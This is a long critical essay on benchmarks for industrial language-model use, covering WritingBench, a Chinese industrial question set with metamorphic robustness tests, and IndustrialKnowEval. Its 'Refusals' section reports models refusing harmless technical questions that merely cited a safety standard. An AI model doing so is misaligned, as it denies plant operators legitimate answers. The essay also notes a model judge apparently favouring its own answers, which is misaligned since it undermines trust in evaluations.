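Trained human judges are more careful than casual voters, but they can also reward how an answer sounds. Li, Jiang and Liu (2025), in *AI Development and Innovation*, compared American and Chinese models from 2023, using at least three raters for each conversational or writing answer. The raters judged translations partly on fluency and scenario simulations partly on empathy. To weight the combined results, nine experts each divided 100 points among three abilities, giving an average of 40.56 to language proficiency, 32.22 to knowledge of academic subjects, and 27.22 to safety and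 responsibility. With these weights, a model that gains ten points in language can lose twelve in subject knowledge and still come out ahead. "Safety" here means responding properly to malicious or aggressive prompts, so the safety score would not catch a polite reply that recommends the wrong hose.

### Learning to write well

Some writing prompts are as far from industrial use as Li and colleagues suggest. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) lists typical style requirements, such as a humorous tone, metaphors, the voice of a Tang dynasty poet, or an appeal to the reader's emotions. *HoWToBench* (2026) sets completion, guided and open writing tasks, and uses reference texts by human experts in its evaluation. A model does well on such tests by writing as a good human writer might.

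*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is harder to dismiss. Literature and art account for fewer than a fifth of its 1,239 prompts. The rest cover business, law, education, advertising, and "academic and engineering" writing, which includes engineering reports, test reports and technical documentation. Many prompts come with source material, such as financial statements or legal clauses, that the answer has to use. (Of the 17 kinds of document in the engineering group, 12 are research texts such as abstracts, acknowledgments and thesis defence scripts.)

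For each prompt, a language model writes five criteria and describes what deserves each grade. A smaller critic model, which Wu and colleagues trained on 50,000 graded examples, scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the scores are averaged. The critic agreed with human preferences in 83% of cases. Those preferences came from five annotators with backgrounds in linguistics, who can judge whether a test report is clear and follows the instructions, but probably not whether its measurements make sense.

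Wu and colleagues also tried fixed criteria that experts had written for each domain. With these criteria, ChatGPT's judgments matched the annotators' preferences in 40% of cases, against 69% with general criteria and 79% with criteria written for each prompt. They attribute the low agreement to how much tasks vary within each domain. Domain experts and linguists might instead look for different things in a document, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

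Wu and colleagues also limit the critic's input to 2,048 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), but 171 of the prompts are longer than 3,000 tokens. If the limit covers the prompt and answer together, the critic does not receive all the source material for those prompts and so cannot check whether the answer used it correctly. If the limit covers only the answer, the critic does not receive the end of a long report.

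Wu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, further on 12,000 writing samples, and their WritingBench scores rose from 7.43 and 6.35 to 8.49 each. ChatGPT-4o, a far stronger general model, scored 8.16. The small models were ahead even in academic and engineering writing, with 8.4 and 8.5 against 8.1. The critic's help in selecting the samples explains little of the gain, because training on all 24,000 samples without selection produced almost the same scores. The small models also improved greatly on a second writing benchmark, so they had learned something about writing, but they can hardly have learned much engineering. A developer could therefore raise a model's WritingBench score considerably without making it any more dependable when it states a pressure limit.

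The detailed scores fit this reading. On prompts with a formatting requirement, ChatGPT-4o averaged 8.9 on the format criteria and 8.2 on all criteria. Wu and colleagues found similar gaps for other advanced models and say that the remaining criteria mostly concern content, such as depth and the use of source material. A model could therefore write a test report that has all the required headings but lacks depth.

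### Length and variety

A judge's preference for longer answers is partly reasonable, because detailed answers are often better. In an industrial answer, though, every added detail is another chance to be wrong. If each factual claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims is entirely correct 82% of the time, and one with thirty claims only 55%. Something similar happened on *IndustryBench*, where 12 of 13 models scored lower when they reasoned at length, mainly because their longer final answers included safety-critical details that the sources did not support.

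Variety raises a similar conflict. Liu, Lei and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 for writing and role play, to encourage longer and more diverse answers. For tasks with fixed answers they set it to 0.1. Wu and colleagues use 0.7 for all of WritingBench. If a model gives word $i$ a probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

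According to Li and colleagues, randomness makes open conversation more diverse, while industrial use requires consistency. Variety is welcome in poems on the same theme, but a model should not recommend a different hose for the same job from one shift to the next. Suppose a model has to choose between "anti-static" and "plastic" for the hose in the grinding workshop, and favours "anti-static", the right word, by nine to one at temperature 1. At 0.7 it still writes "plastic" in about 4% of its replies, and at 0.1 it practically never does.

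Writing scores measured at a temperature of 0.7 come from a setting that an industrial plant would probably avoid. The usual practice of averaging grades also hides contradictions between a model's replies to the same question, because each reply can still get good marks.

### Why conversation still matters

The original plan for IndustryBench was to draw questions from real dialogues in which industrial buyers question sellers, as well as from national standards and product records. In a pilot, many of the dialogue questions depended on transaction details missing from the extracted question, and some answers contained claims that were hard to confirm outside the dialogue. It was unclear whether a model's rank in the pilot reflected industrial knowledge or its handling of conversational phrasing and missing context, so IndustryBench left the dialogues out.

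That was a reasonable decision for a test that needs answers traceable to a source, but missing context is normal in a plant. An operator might ask whether a hose will fit "the old vacuum cleaner", and the best reply is to ask which one. Operators talk to assistants, and a model that knows the standard but misunderstands the question or explains the answer badly is not much use. Exam questions include all the necessary context, so they cannot reveal this weakness.

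Conversation tests can reveal some of what matters in industrial use. On SuperCLUE, iFLYTEK's SparkDesk won or tied 59.5% of its comparisons with ChatGPT on opening questions but only 32.6% on follow-ups, while GPT-4 stayed at about 95% on both. That difference is relevant to industrial tasks such as fault-finding, which often takes several messages. Conversation tests can also use prompts that are closer to the way people really ask questions. HKU Business School collected many of the conversational prompts for its Chinese evaluation through online questionnaires to ordinary users, and corrected only the typing errors.

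Following instructions matters too, and compliance with some instructions is easy to check. One WritingBench prompt asks for a pet salon slogan of 10 to 15 words, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a six-word slogan. A model that fails to meet a word limit may also fail to follow an industrial instruction, such as to list only the steps that a shift worker is authorised to take.

Whether a model asks for missing information is harder to test with these benchmarks. SuperCLUE's follow-up questions are fixed in advance, so a model that asked "Which vacuum cleaner?" would receive the next scripted question instead of an answer. HoWToBench gives each task in a single round. In an industrial conversation test, the tester could leave out a detail, such as the type of dust, and supply it only if the model asks. The tester could then check the final recommendation against the relevant standard, which would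 keep answers traceable, a goal of IndustryBench.

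## How did models do on the first Chinese industrial question set?

Li and colleagues saw shortcomings in existing tests, so they collected 1,200 industrial questions in Chinese, 150 for each of their eight sectors. The team came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the China Academy of Industrial Internet in Beijing. They tested models from 2023 on the questions, and GPT-4 did best, with an accuracy of 0.59. They published the results in 2024, and a two-page poster version, *On the Accuracy and Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), appeared at a conference in Hong Kong the same year.

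### Where the questions came from

The questions come from three sources. The first is a national question bank for vocational retraining, which tests whether workers know the production rules of their trade. The second is a set of national training guidelines for students who want a career in the sector. The third is government agencies' production safety rules, which the team considers more targeted and detailed than the other two.

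Unlike C-Eval, CMMLU and AGIEval, the question set covers steelmaking and mining. Its format differs much less from those benchmarks. Most questions are multiple-choice, and others are true/false because much of the source material was in that form. The set also includes some open-ended questions.

Questions from a national question bank may have been in the models' training data and raised their scores, but Li and colleagues do not mention contamination among their study's limitations.

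Twenty experts with experience in particular sectors marked the open-ended answers after a short training course. Each questionnaire showed one question and one answer without naming the model, and a majority vote settled disagreements. If the experts were spread evenly, each sector had only two or three. The marking criteria came mainly from the Gaokao, which was not designed to judge whether a repair instruction is safe to follow.

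A model's accuracy is a weighted average over the three types of question, but the paper gives neither the weights nor the number of questions of each type. This makes low scores hard to interpret, because guessing gives 50% on true/false questions and 25% on four-option ones. On a test with 70% four-option and 30% true/false questions, for example, guessing would give 32.5%, close to the weakest model's score of 33%.

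### Rewording the questions

To measure robustness, the team used metamorphic testing, a software-testing method that computer scientists introduced in 1998. It helps when a tester can't easily tell whether a program's output is correct. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels the sentiment of a text. Replacing a word with a synonym that carries the same sentiment should not change the label. If the label does change, at least one of the two labels is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct label.

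Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general rule as

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), f(x_2)).$$

Here $x_1$ is the original question, $x_2$ is the altered one, and $f(x)$ is the model's answer to a question $x$. $\mathcal{R}_i$ is the relation between the two questions, such as "$x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$". $\mathcal{R}_o$ is the relation that should then hold between the answers, usually that they are the same.

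Li and colleagues call the original question the seed and the altered versions its variants. They made variants in eight ways, using only multiple-choice and true/false questions because free-text answers are hard to compare automatically. A model's robustness is the share of variants it answers the same way as the seed.

Here is an invented true/false question whose correct answer is "false": "Workers must stay 100 cm from the belt, so a worker standing 80 cm away is following the rule." Two of the eight changes, reordering the options and adding an irrelevant one, do not apply because the question has no options. The other six could produce the following variants, with a hypothetical model's answers in the last column.

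| Change | Altered text | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | "... stay 1 m from the belt ..." | false | true |
| Precision | "... standing 80.0 cm away ..." | false | false |
| Synonym | "... from the conveyor ..." | false | false |
| Industry context | "In the mining industry, ..." | false | false |
| Safety-law context | "Considering the Work Safety Law, ..." | false | false |
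| Reversed logic | "... is not following the rule." | true | true |

Suppose the model answered "false" to the seed. It gave the same answer to four of the six variants, so its robustness is 4/6, or 0.67. But it made only one mistake, on the change of units. It answered the reversed statement correctly, and that answer still lowered its score. If it had overlooked the word "not", it would have scored 5/6.

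So the definition does not suit reversed logic, even though the paper lists the reversed questions among its "equivalent variants". Cho and colleagues catalogue these eight changes among 191 such relations, and they list added negation as a change that should alter the answer. Reversing a multiple-choice question can also change the number of correct options. If one of four options correctly answers "Which of these may a worker touch?", the other three correctly answer "Which of these may a worker not touch?"

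Li and colleagues treat a high score on reversed logic as a sign of good reasoning, so they probably counted the opposite answer as correct. If they applied their definition literally, a high score would mean a model tended to ignore the negation.

Changing a number's precision is not always harmless either. The paper gives the example of replacing 3.7 m with 3.70 m. The two values are equal, but an engineer may read 3.70 m as a more precise measurement.

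The paper reports 12,431 variants, but its counts for the eight sectors add up to 11,231. The difference is exactly 1,200, the number of seeds, so the team probably counted the seeds twice. Even the lower figure works out to more than nine variants per seed, so some of the eight changes must have produced more than one variant of the same question.

### Accuracy

The team agreed with the vendors to name only the six most accurate models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Baidu's Ernie, iFLYTEK's Spark, Kunlun's Tiangong and 360's ZhiNao. The other four appear as AN_Model 1 to 4. By elimination, they are from Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and Cloudwalk, but readers cannot tell which of them scored 0.33.

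The team also tried Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2, but left them out of the main results because both scored below 0.1. A lack of knowledge can hardly explain such low scores, since guessing would score higher on the closed questions and Huang and colleagues had measured 50.5% on C-Eval for an earlier version of Claude. The two models more likely refused to answer or replied in a form that the scoring did not recognise. Leaving them out was reasonable, but the same problem could have lowered the other models' scores by amounts too small to notice.

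To understand why the Chinese models trailed GPT-4, Li and colleagues read ten answers from each sector. They found that the GPT models did better on questions involving mathematics, and the Chinese models on questions with specialised Chinese terms. The GPT models also gave clearer explanations in open-ended answers, for which the experts gave them higher marks. Li and colleagues do not report separate scores for the open-ended questions, so readers can't tell how much of GPT-4's lead came from clearer writing.

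The team also reports a standard deviation of 0.2 in accuracy. That cannot be the spread of the ten models' scores, because ten numbers between 0.33 and 0.59 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.14.

### Robustness

Li and colleagues calculated robustness separately for seeds a model had answered correctly and seeds it had answered wrongly. GPT-4 kept its correct answers on 76% of the variants, GPT-3.5 on 72%, and the Chinese models on between 50% and 71%.

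The figures for wrong answers get little attention in the paper, but they matter to an operator who rewords a question to check the reply. GPT-4 kept its wrong answers on 75.6% of the variants, almost as often as its correct ones. If a share $a$ of a model's answers is correct, and the model keeps correct answers at a rate $r_c$ and wrong ones at a rate $r_w$, the chance that an answer is correct, given that it survived one rewording, is

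$$\frac{a\,r_c}{a\,r_c + (1-a)\,r_w}.$$

GPT-4's accuracy was 0.59, and the calculated share of correct answers among those it repeated after a rewording was also 0.59, so an operator learned nothing new from getting the same answer twice. Tiangong repeated 70% of its correct answers and 44% of its wrong ones. If half of its original answers were correct, 62% of the answers it repeated would be correct.

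Spark was the only model that kept wrong answers more often than correct ones. The team first tested version 1.0 and told iFLYTEK that its robustness was poor. The company then released version 2.0, which did much better, especially in keeping wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that iFLYTEK trained the model on altered questions or gave it fixed rules. The paper mentions no other vendor that received such feedback, so Spark's score is not strictly comparable with the rest.

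The next table shows how often models kept a correct answer after each kind of change. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight Chinese models.

| Change | Example from the paper | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "USB" becomes "U-PAN" | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.68–0.97 |
| Industry context | "In xxx industry, ..." | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61–0.89 |
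| Precision | 3.7m becomes 3.70m | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.45–0.86 |
| Safety-law context | "Consider xxx law, ..." | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.58–0.83 |
| Units | 100cm becomes 1m | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.33–0.92 |
| Reversed logic | "should" becomes "should not" | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.46–0.71 |
| Extra option | a fifth option, E | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.46–0.79 |
| Option order | two options swap places | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.46–0.65 |

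Option order and reversed logic caused the Chinese models the most trouble compared with the GPT models, whose scores were on average 37% and 40% higher on these two changes. The team attributes the gap on option order to GPT-4's better understanding of the question and its options. Guessing may be a simpler explanation. As before, let $k$ be the share of four-option questions that a model can answer outright. It also gets a quarter of the rest right by luck, and after a change of order it would be lucky again on only a quarter of those. The share of correct answers it keeps is then

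$$\frac{k + (1-k)/16}{a}.$$

GPT-4's accuracy of 0.59 corresponds to a $k$ of 0.45 and a predicted score of 0.83, compared with a measured score of 0.79. The weakest model, with an accuracy of 0.33, has a predicted score of 0.49 and a measured score of 0.46. This check is rough because the accuracy figures include other types of question. Still, lucky guesses may explain much of the apparent sensitivity to option order.

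The same reasoning explains why ChatGPT's average hardly changed when Huang and colleagues shuffled the options in C-Eval. After each shuffle, the model loses some correct guesses and gains about as many new ones. Many of the individual answers, which an operator depends on, still change.

Li and colleagues conclude that Chinese models match or beat the GPT models on questions that depend on industrial terminology, but the scores give this little support. Only AN_Model 4 beat GPT-4 on synonyms, by 0.97 to 0.96, and the other seven Chinese models scored below both GPT models. The comparison may also favour AN_Model 4, because the team tested each model only on variants of the questions it had answered correctly. AN_Model 4 had answered about a third correctly, probably the easier ones.

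AN_Model 4 also led on changes of units, but that lead may reflect only a few questions. Its score of 0.9167 is 11/12 to four decimal places, and GPT-4's 0.8667 is 13/15. Nine of the ten scores for unit changes match fractions with a denominator of 17 or less, which would be very unlikely if the team had tested hundreds of variants. If 11/12 and 13/15 are the actual counts, AN_Model 4 changed one answer and GPT-4 changed two.

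### Figures that do not fit together

GPT-4's overall robustness is 0.76, but its lowest score for any single change is 0.79, and a weighted average of its eight scores can't be lower than the lowest one. GPT-3.5 has the same problem, with 0.72 overall and a lowest score of 0.77. The plain average of GPT-4's eight scores is 0.88, so GPT-4 lost either 12% or 24% of its correct answers when questions were reworded, depending on which figure is right. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference, which for a plant would mean twice as many changed answers.

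The paper also names AN_Model 4 as the least accurate model in its section on accuracy, but AN_Model 2 in its section on robustness. It uses AN_Model 2, which was also the least robust, as part of its evidence that robustness "strongly correlates" with accuracy. If AN_Model 4 was the least accurate, it is a counterexample, because it was slightly more robust than Ernie, one of the six most accurate models. AN_Model 1 and AN_Model 3 were also more robust than Ernie. The link between accuracy and robustness is therefore clear only for GPT-4, which was best at both.

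It is also unclear how many of the recorded failures were genuine mistakes, since Li and colleagues report no manual check of their variants. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three models with general language tasks, and a later version of GPT-4 failed 14% of them. When they checked 937 of the failures from all three models by hand, only about 60% were genuine mistakes. Most of the false alarms came from limits of the method, which alters texts automatically and sometimes changes the right answer in doing so. The share of genuine mistakes may be different for the industrial questions, because Cho and colleagues' tests included free-text answers, which are harder to compare than a letter or a "true".

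### Differences between sectors

The models' average robustness ranged from 0.66 in the power sector to 0.72 in equipment manufacturing. The GPT models had their largest lead in electronics, where they averaged 0.90 and the Chinese models averaged 0.65.

Li and colleagues suggest that this depends on how much good text about each sector is available online for training. As a rough measure, they searched for each sector in Chinese on Google and Baidu and counted the results. Electronics had the most results on Google, 56.7 million, which fits the GPT models' high score in that sector. On Baidu, power and building materials had the most results, but robustness in those sectors was relatively low. The team says this is because most of the Baidu pages contained general information with little bearing on industrial work.

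This is weak evidence for an effect of training data, because there are only eight sectors and the team needed a separate explanation for each search engine. Baidu also gave exactly 100 million results for both power and building materials, which looks like an upper limit on its counter. The sector scores are uncertain too, since a model's accuracy on 150 questions has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

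### Refusals

Some models refused to answer when a question mentioned safety. One question cites a national standard on safety in the design of production equipment, then states that an integrated operational amplifier, a common electronic component, is essentially a multistage direct-coupled amplifier. Some Chinese models declined to answer it, but correctly replied "true" when the team deleted the reference to the standard.

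GPT-3.5 and MiniMax's model returned a special code when they rejected a question for security reasons, which suggests that a filter was involved. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which may have made it harder for a filter to distinguish a workshop rule from a sensitive request.

Li and colleagues excluded refused variants from the robustness scores and do not report how many there were. A model could therefore refuse every question that cited a safety standard and still have a high robustness score. Such a model would be of little use to plant operators, who have good reason to mention safety rules.

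### How large was the gap to C-Eval?

Li and colleagues call the industrial scores "far inferior" to those on general benchmarks and give two examples. The first is GPT-3.5's 86% on LAMBADA, an English test of predicting a passage's last word, which has little to do with Chinese industrial knowledge. The second is GPT-4's score of over 74% on the social science questions in C-Eval. This is a much closer comparison, but GPT-4 scored higher in social science than in C-Eval's other three subject groups.

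GPT-4 averaged 66.4% over all of C-Eval without solved examples and 68.7% with five, which is seven to ten points above its industrial score of 59%. The gap is too large to be chance, since 1,200 questions give a margin of error of about three points. Part of it could still come from the mix of question types, because the score depends on how many questions are true/false or open-ended.

GPT-4 averaged 55.3% on C-Eval's four engineer exams, about four points below its industrial score. Its overall C-Eval average would have overestimated the industrial score by up to ten points, but the engineer exams alone would have given a fairly good estimate. This is only one model, so it doesn't show that the engineer exams predict industrial scores in general.

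The poor choice of comparisons does not undermine the team's conclusion that an accuracy below 60% was too low for industrial use. If a plant's staff asked 200 such questions a day, a model with 59% accuracy would give about 82 wrong answers. Even a model that matched GPT-4's average on C-Eval would give more than 60.

All ten models date from 2023 and newer ones have replaced them, so their scores are little help in judging the models a plant could use now. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested 18 models on a much larger set of 43,282 industrial questions.

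## How much does an industrial score depend on the form of the question?

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Beihang University in Beijing, published IndustrialKnowEval, a benchmark of 43,282 industrial questions, in November 2026. Some are multiple-choice and others require a written answer. The team also converted two samples of 1,400 questions to a single form each, so the results show how much a score depends on the form of the question and the grading method.

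The questions cover aerospace, electric power, metallurgy, chemicals, petroleum, cars and rail transit. They have four levels adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning goals by the kind of thinking they require.

| Level | Form of answer | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | one of four options | 10,945 | What does a transformer do in a power transmission system? |
| Comprehension | one of four options | 10,919 | In what order does an airborne balloon launched by missile deploy? |
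| Reasoning | every correct option, at least two of four | 10,930 | What can carbon dust do to a spacecraft entering Titan's atmosphere? |
| Engineering application | free text | 10,488 | Why does a grid with much wind and solar power need energy storage? |

### Writing and filtering the questions

The team collected public standards, research papers and textbooks and converted them to plain text. Their scripts deleted images and tables as noise, along with advertisements and garbled characters. Losing the tables matters for an industrial test, because standards often put their limits and dimensions there.

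Alibaba's Qwen-Plus then wrote one question per level from each of 12,151 source texts, 48,604 in total. It followed templates that the team had designed with seven specialists from companies and 15 experienced researchers. Scripts removed 3,100 questions for problems such as answers that could not be traced to the source text. Human reviewers repaired 7,266 questions that had failed a check and removed another 2,222, which left 43,282.

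Of the questions the reviewers removed, 745 could not be answered without the source document. Reviewers could keep a question about what a transformer does but had to remove one about the efficiency of a particular paper's prototype at 85% load. They missed some questions that depend on their source. One remaining memory question asks about "the described radar emitter classification framework", although the reviewers' rules list "the described system" as a warning sign. Another asks which factors threaten underground mine safety "according to TOPSIS analysis", a method of ranking alternatives, without saying whose analysis it means. Fourteen of the 18 models got it wrong, and Wang and colleagues concede that the answer is hard to infer from general knowledge.

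In one question, the symbol for a carbonyl group, C=O, seems to have become "c=0". Such errors are unsurprising, because two experts had to check each of about 45,500 questions, which would take each expert 758 hours at one minute per question. GPT-5 received 2 points out of 10 for its explanation of a disturbance near zero frequency.

On 6.8% of the questions with options, at least 12 of the 18 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. The models may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong.

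The team had Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 new questions from 100 of the source texts to check whether questions written by Qwen-Plus favoured Qwen models. Twelve models ranked similarly on both sets of questions, with a correlation of 0.79, and the team found no sign that Qwen models did better on the Qwen-Plus questions. But the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.37 to 0.91.

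Both versions share the same sources and template, so comparing them can't reveal a weakness that comes from the sources or the template. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) describes how some models put so much detail into the questions they write that the questions become too easy, which makes small models look better than they are. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), by contrast, cites studies in which students sometimes scored lower on questions written by a language model, even though experts had reviewed the questions favourably.

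### What 18 models scored

The overall score is the average over all questions. An answer to a question with options counts as 0 or 1, and a written answer counts as its grade divided by ten. Scores ranged from 0.395 for Alibaba's tiny Qwen3-0.6B to 0.829 for GPT-6-sol, with GPT-5 second at 0.769. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, describes GPT-6-sol as a mid-priced model, less powerful than OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra.

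A plant that wants to run a model on its own computers may gain less from a larger model than it expects. In the Qwen3 family, the score rose from 0.395 to 0.657 as the model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), but a further increase to 14 billion added only about 0.02.

Every model scored highest in electric power (0.759 on average) and lowest in metallurgy (0.595). Part of this gap comes from the kinds of question asked, so it doesn't show that models know power stations much better than steelworks. Questions that ask for a specific value, such as a temperature or a concentration, make up 43% of the memory questions in metallurgy and 8% of those in power. When Wang and colleagues gave each kind of question the same weight in every sector, metallurgy trailed the other sectors by 5.4 points instead of 9.1 on questions with answer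 options.

Questions about precise values were the hardest kind of memory question for all 18 models. GPT-6-sol got 26% of them wrong and GPT-5 got 43% wrong, compared with at most 7% and 22%, respectively, on any other kind of memory question. One question asks for the best pH for treating acidic wastewater that contains manganese with a coagulant made from red mud, a waste product of aluminium production. The answer is 8, and GPT-5 chose 4. Some of the values may appear only in the source document, so the error rates probably overstate how often models get well-established values wrong.

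Most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and were told to reply with letters only. This probably lowered their scores only slightly. When 11 models, not including GPT-6-sol, reasoned first, their scores rose by an average of 0.028 on the reasoning questions and 0.006 on the engineering questions.

### One set of answers, several scores

On the reasoning questions, the same answer can get very different scores under different scoring rules. For the mine safety question, the correct set was A, B and C, and GPT-5 chose A and B. The benchmark uses exact matching, which gives this answer 0. The answer would score 2/3 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of options in both sets by the number in either, and 0.8 on F1, which balances wrong choices against omissions.

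The same answers to the reasoning questions, averaged over all 18 models, scored 0.507 under exact matching, 0.784 under the Jaccard index and 0.853 under F1. A reader who saw only the F1 figure would conclude that reasoning is easier for models than recall.

These figures don't show which kind of mistake a model makes. About 70% of the GPT models' errors were adding wrong options, while the DeepSeek models' most common error was leaving out correct ones. If the options were hazards to check before entering a tank, adding a wrong one would waste time, but leaving out a correct one could kill somebody.

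Repeated attempts can distort scores too. Wang and colleagues asked four models each reasoning question five times, at a temperature of 1, and calculated Pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* replies is correct. On the Chinese questions, GPT-5 rose from 0.577 with one reply to 0.634 with five. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.379 to 0.652, overtaking GPT-5.

Llama gained because its replies were inconsistent. Its five replies were all right or all wrong on only 44% of the questions, compared with 89% for GPT-5. The published figures imply that Llama answered roughly a tenth of the questions correctly every time, and GPT-5 just over half. Pass@5 is useful when someone can recognise the right reply among five, but an operator who could do that would seldom need to ask the model.

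### Taking the options away

On the full benchmark, the form of the question changes along with the level, so a lower score could be due to either. To separate the two effects, the team drew two samples of 350 questions per level. They converted every question in one sample to multiple choice, with four options and one correct answer, and every question in the other to an open question. Experts reviewed each converted question.

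The team graded the open answers in two ways. Under the partial-credit rule, an LLM judge gives 1 to 10 points for accuracy, completeness, relevance and conciseness, and an answer with a factual error gets at most 5. Under the strict rule, an answer counts as correct only if it covers every key point of the reference answer and contradicts none of them.

| Form and grading | Memory | Comprehension | Reasoning | Engineering |
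|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 0.740 | 0.805 | 0.695 | 0.989 (GPT-5), 0.974 (Qwen-Plus) |
| Open, partial credit, Qwen-Plus as judge | 0.482 | 0.561 | 0.522 | 0.715 |
| Open, partial credit, GPT-6-sol as judge | 0.520 | 0.572 | 0.525 | 0.553 |
| Open, strict, Qwen-Plus as judge | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.059 | 0.180 (Qwen-Plus) |
| Open, strict, GPT-6-sol as judge | 0.356 | 0.287 | 0.141 | not reported |

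Reasoning scored below comprehension in 51 of the 52 comparisons that held form and grading fixed, so questions that require a model to combine several facts seem harder. Memory scored below comprehension when questions had answer options or graders gave partial credit, but above it under the strict rule.

The memory questions are the closest to C-Eval and CMMLU in content and form. On these, the models averaged 0.740 with options. Corrected for guessing, they knew about 65% of the answers. Without options, they gave a fully correct answer to between 22% and 36% of the questions, depending on the judge. (The partial-credit score of 0.482 isn't a share of correct answers, because even a worthless reply earns 0.1.)

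The comparison is imperfect because the two samples have no questions in common, and 12 models took the single-choice test while 10 took the open one. If the 10 were among the 12, leaving out two models that scored 0.95 each would lower the single-choice average only to about 0.70, so the choice of models would explain little of the gap.

Another problem, which is harder to rule out, is that some questions make little sense without their options, because the options show what kind of answer is wanted. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, converted two English benchmarks to open questions and had to drop more than half of the questions for this reason. Wang and colleagues had Qwen-Plus rewrite their questions to have a definite answer, but if some remained vague, the strict scores are too low.

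Tests that ask the same questions with and without answer options confirm that options raise scores, by varying amounts. The test closest to industrial work is in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Models answered 670 calculation problems about the atmosphere, once with options and once by writing a program to compute the answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without. Ran and colleagues still found gaps of 12 to 27 points after correcting for guessing, accepting any result within 20% of the right one and removing problems with faulty answer keys.

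The models' replies show how the options helped. A model would often compute a value that was far off, find that it was not on the list and pick the nearest option. An operator calculating how much chemical to add to a tank has no such list and would act on the wrong value.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of 11 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 0.66 to 0.51 when the answer options were removed. Guessing explains much of this drop, because correcting 0.66 for guessing gives about 0.55. The best model fell from 0.91 to 0.77, and guessing explains only about three of those 14 points.

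The loss can also be larger for weaker models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a gap between the two forms of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 points for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. *From Small to Large* (2026) likewise concludes, from 2,576 medical questions, that answer options make small models look closer to large ones than they are. A plant that compares a cheap local model with an expensive one by their C-Eval scores may therefore underestimate how much worse the cheap one would perform.

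### Engineering questions that options make easy

GPT-5 and Qwen-Plus answered 98.9% and 97.4% of the multiple-choice engineering questions correctly. Both scores were higher than the average for any level in any other question form. When Qwen-Plus answered engineering questions in its own words, only 18.0% of its answers passed the strict rule, so the questions converted to multiple choice are unlikely to have tested engineering.

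The wrong options are probably the reason. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three for each question, for example by reversing a chain of causes, and each correct option was a condensed version of the reference answer. The team checked that length, numbers or references to the source did not give the correct option away, but a model may pick up other patterns. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU, where people wrote the questions, it scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing.

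A similar test on the converted engineering questions would show whether their options alone reveal the answer. The same doubt applies to the full benchmark's memory, comprehension and reasoning questions because Qwen-Plus generated all their options, although these questions were far from easy for the models.

The strict rule, by contrast, can fail good answers. Of the 195 open engineering answers by Qwen-Plus that earned at least 8 points out of 10, 132 failed the strict rule. Some will have lacked an important step, but others may have omitted details that only the source document treats as essential. For example, the reference answer to a question about why electron tubes are still suitable for high-power uses lists four kinds of microwave device and mentions pulses for detecting stealth aircraft. An engineer could give a good answer without most of those details.

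### Who grades the answers

Qwen-Plus was the main judge of the engineering answers. To check its grading, Wang and colleagues had GPT-6-sol and a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3.7-Plus, regrade all of the nearly 189,000 answers with the same instructions. Qwen-Plus scored the answers 0.14 higher on average than either of them, a larger difference than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 on these questions.

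The three judges ranked the 18 models in much the same order overall, but the order at the top depended on the judge. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.84 between Qwen-Plus and GPT-6-sol and 0.87 between Qwen-Plus and Qwen3.7-Plus. The scores in the last two rows are approximate because they were calculated from the team's published figures.

| Judge | GPT-5's engineering score | GPT-6-sol's engineering score |
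|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6-sol | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.70 | 0.72 |

GPT-6-sol may well favour its own answers. Compared with Qwen-Plus, it rated them 0.199 higher than those of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, so the team used it only as a second judge. Qwen-Plus showed no such preference for models in its own family.

Three experts also graded 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. Among the judges, Qwen-Plus's average grade was 0.088 higher than the experts', Qwen3.7-Plus's was 0.020 lower and GPT-6-sol's was 0.058 lower. GPT-6-sol ranked the answers most like the experts did, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.76 for each of the other two. The sample has fewer than three answers per model, which is too few to show whether GPT-5 or GPT-6-sol gives better engineering answers.

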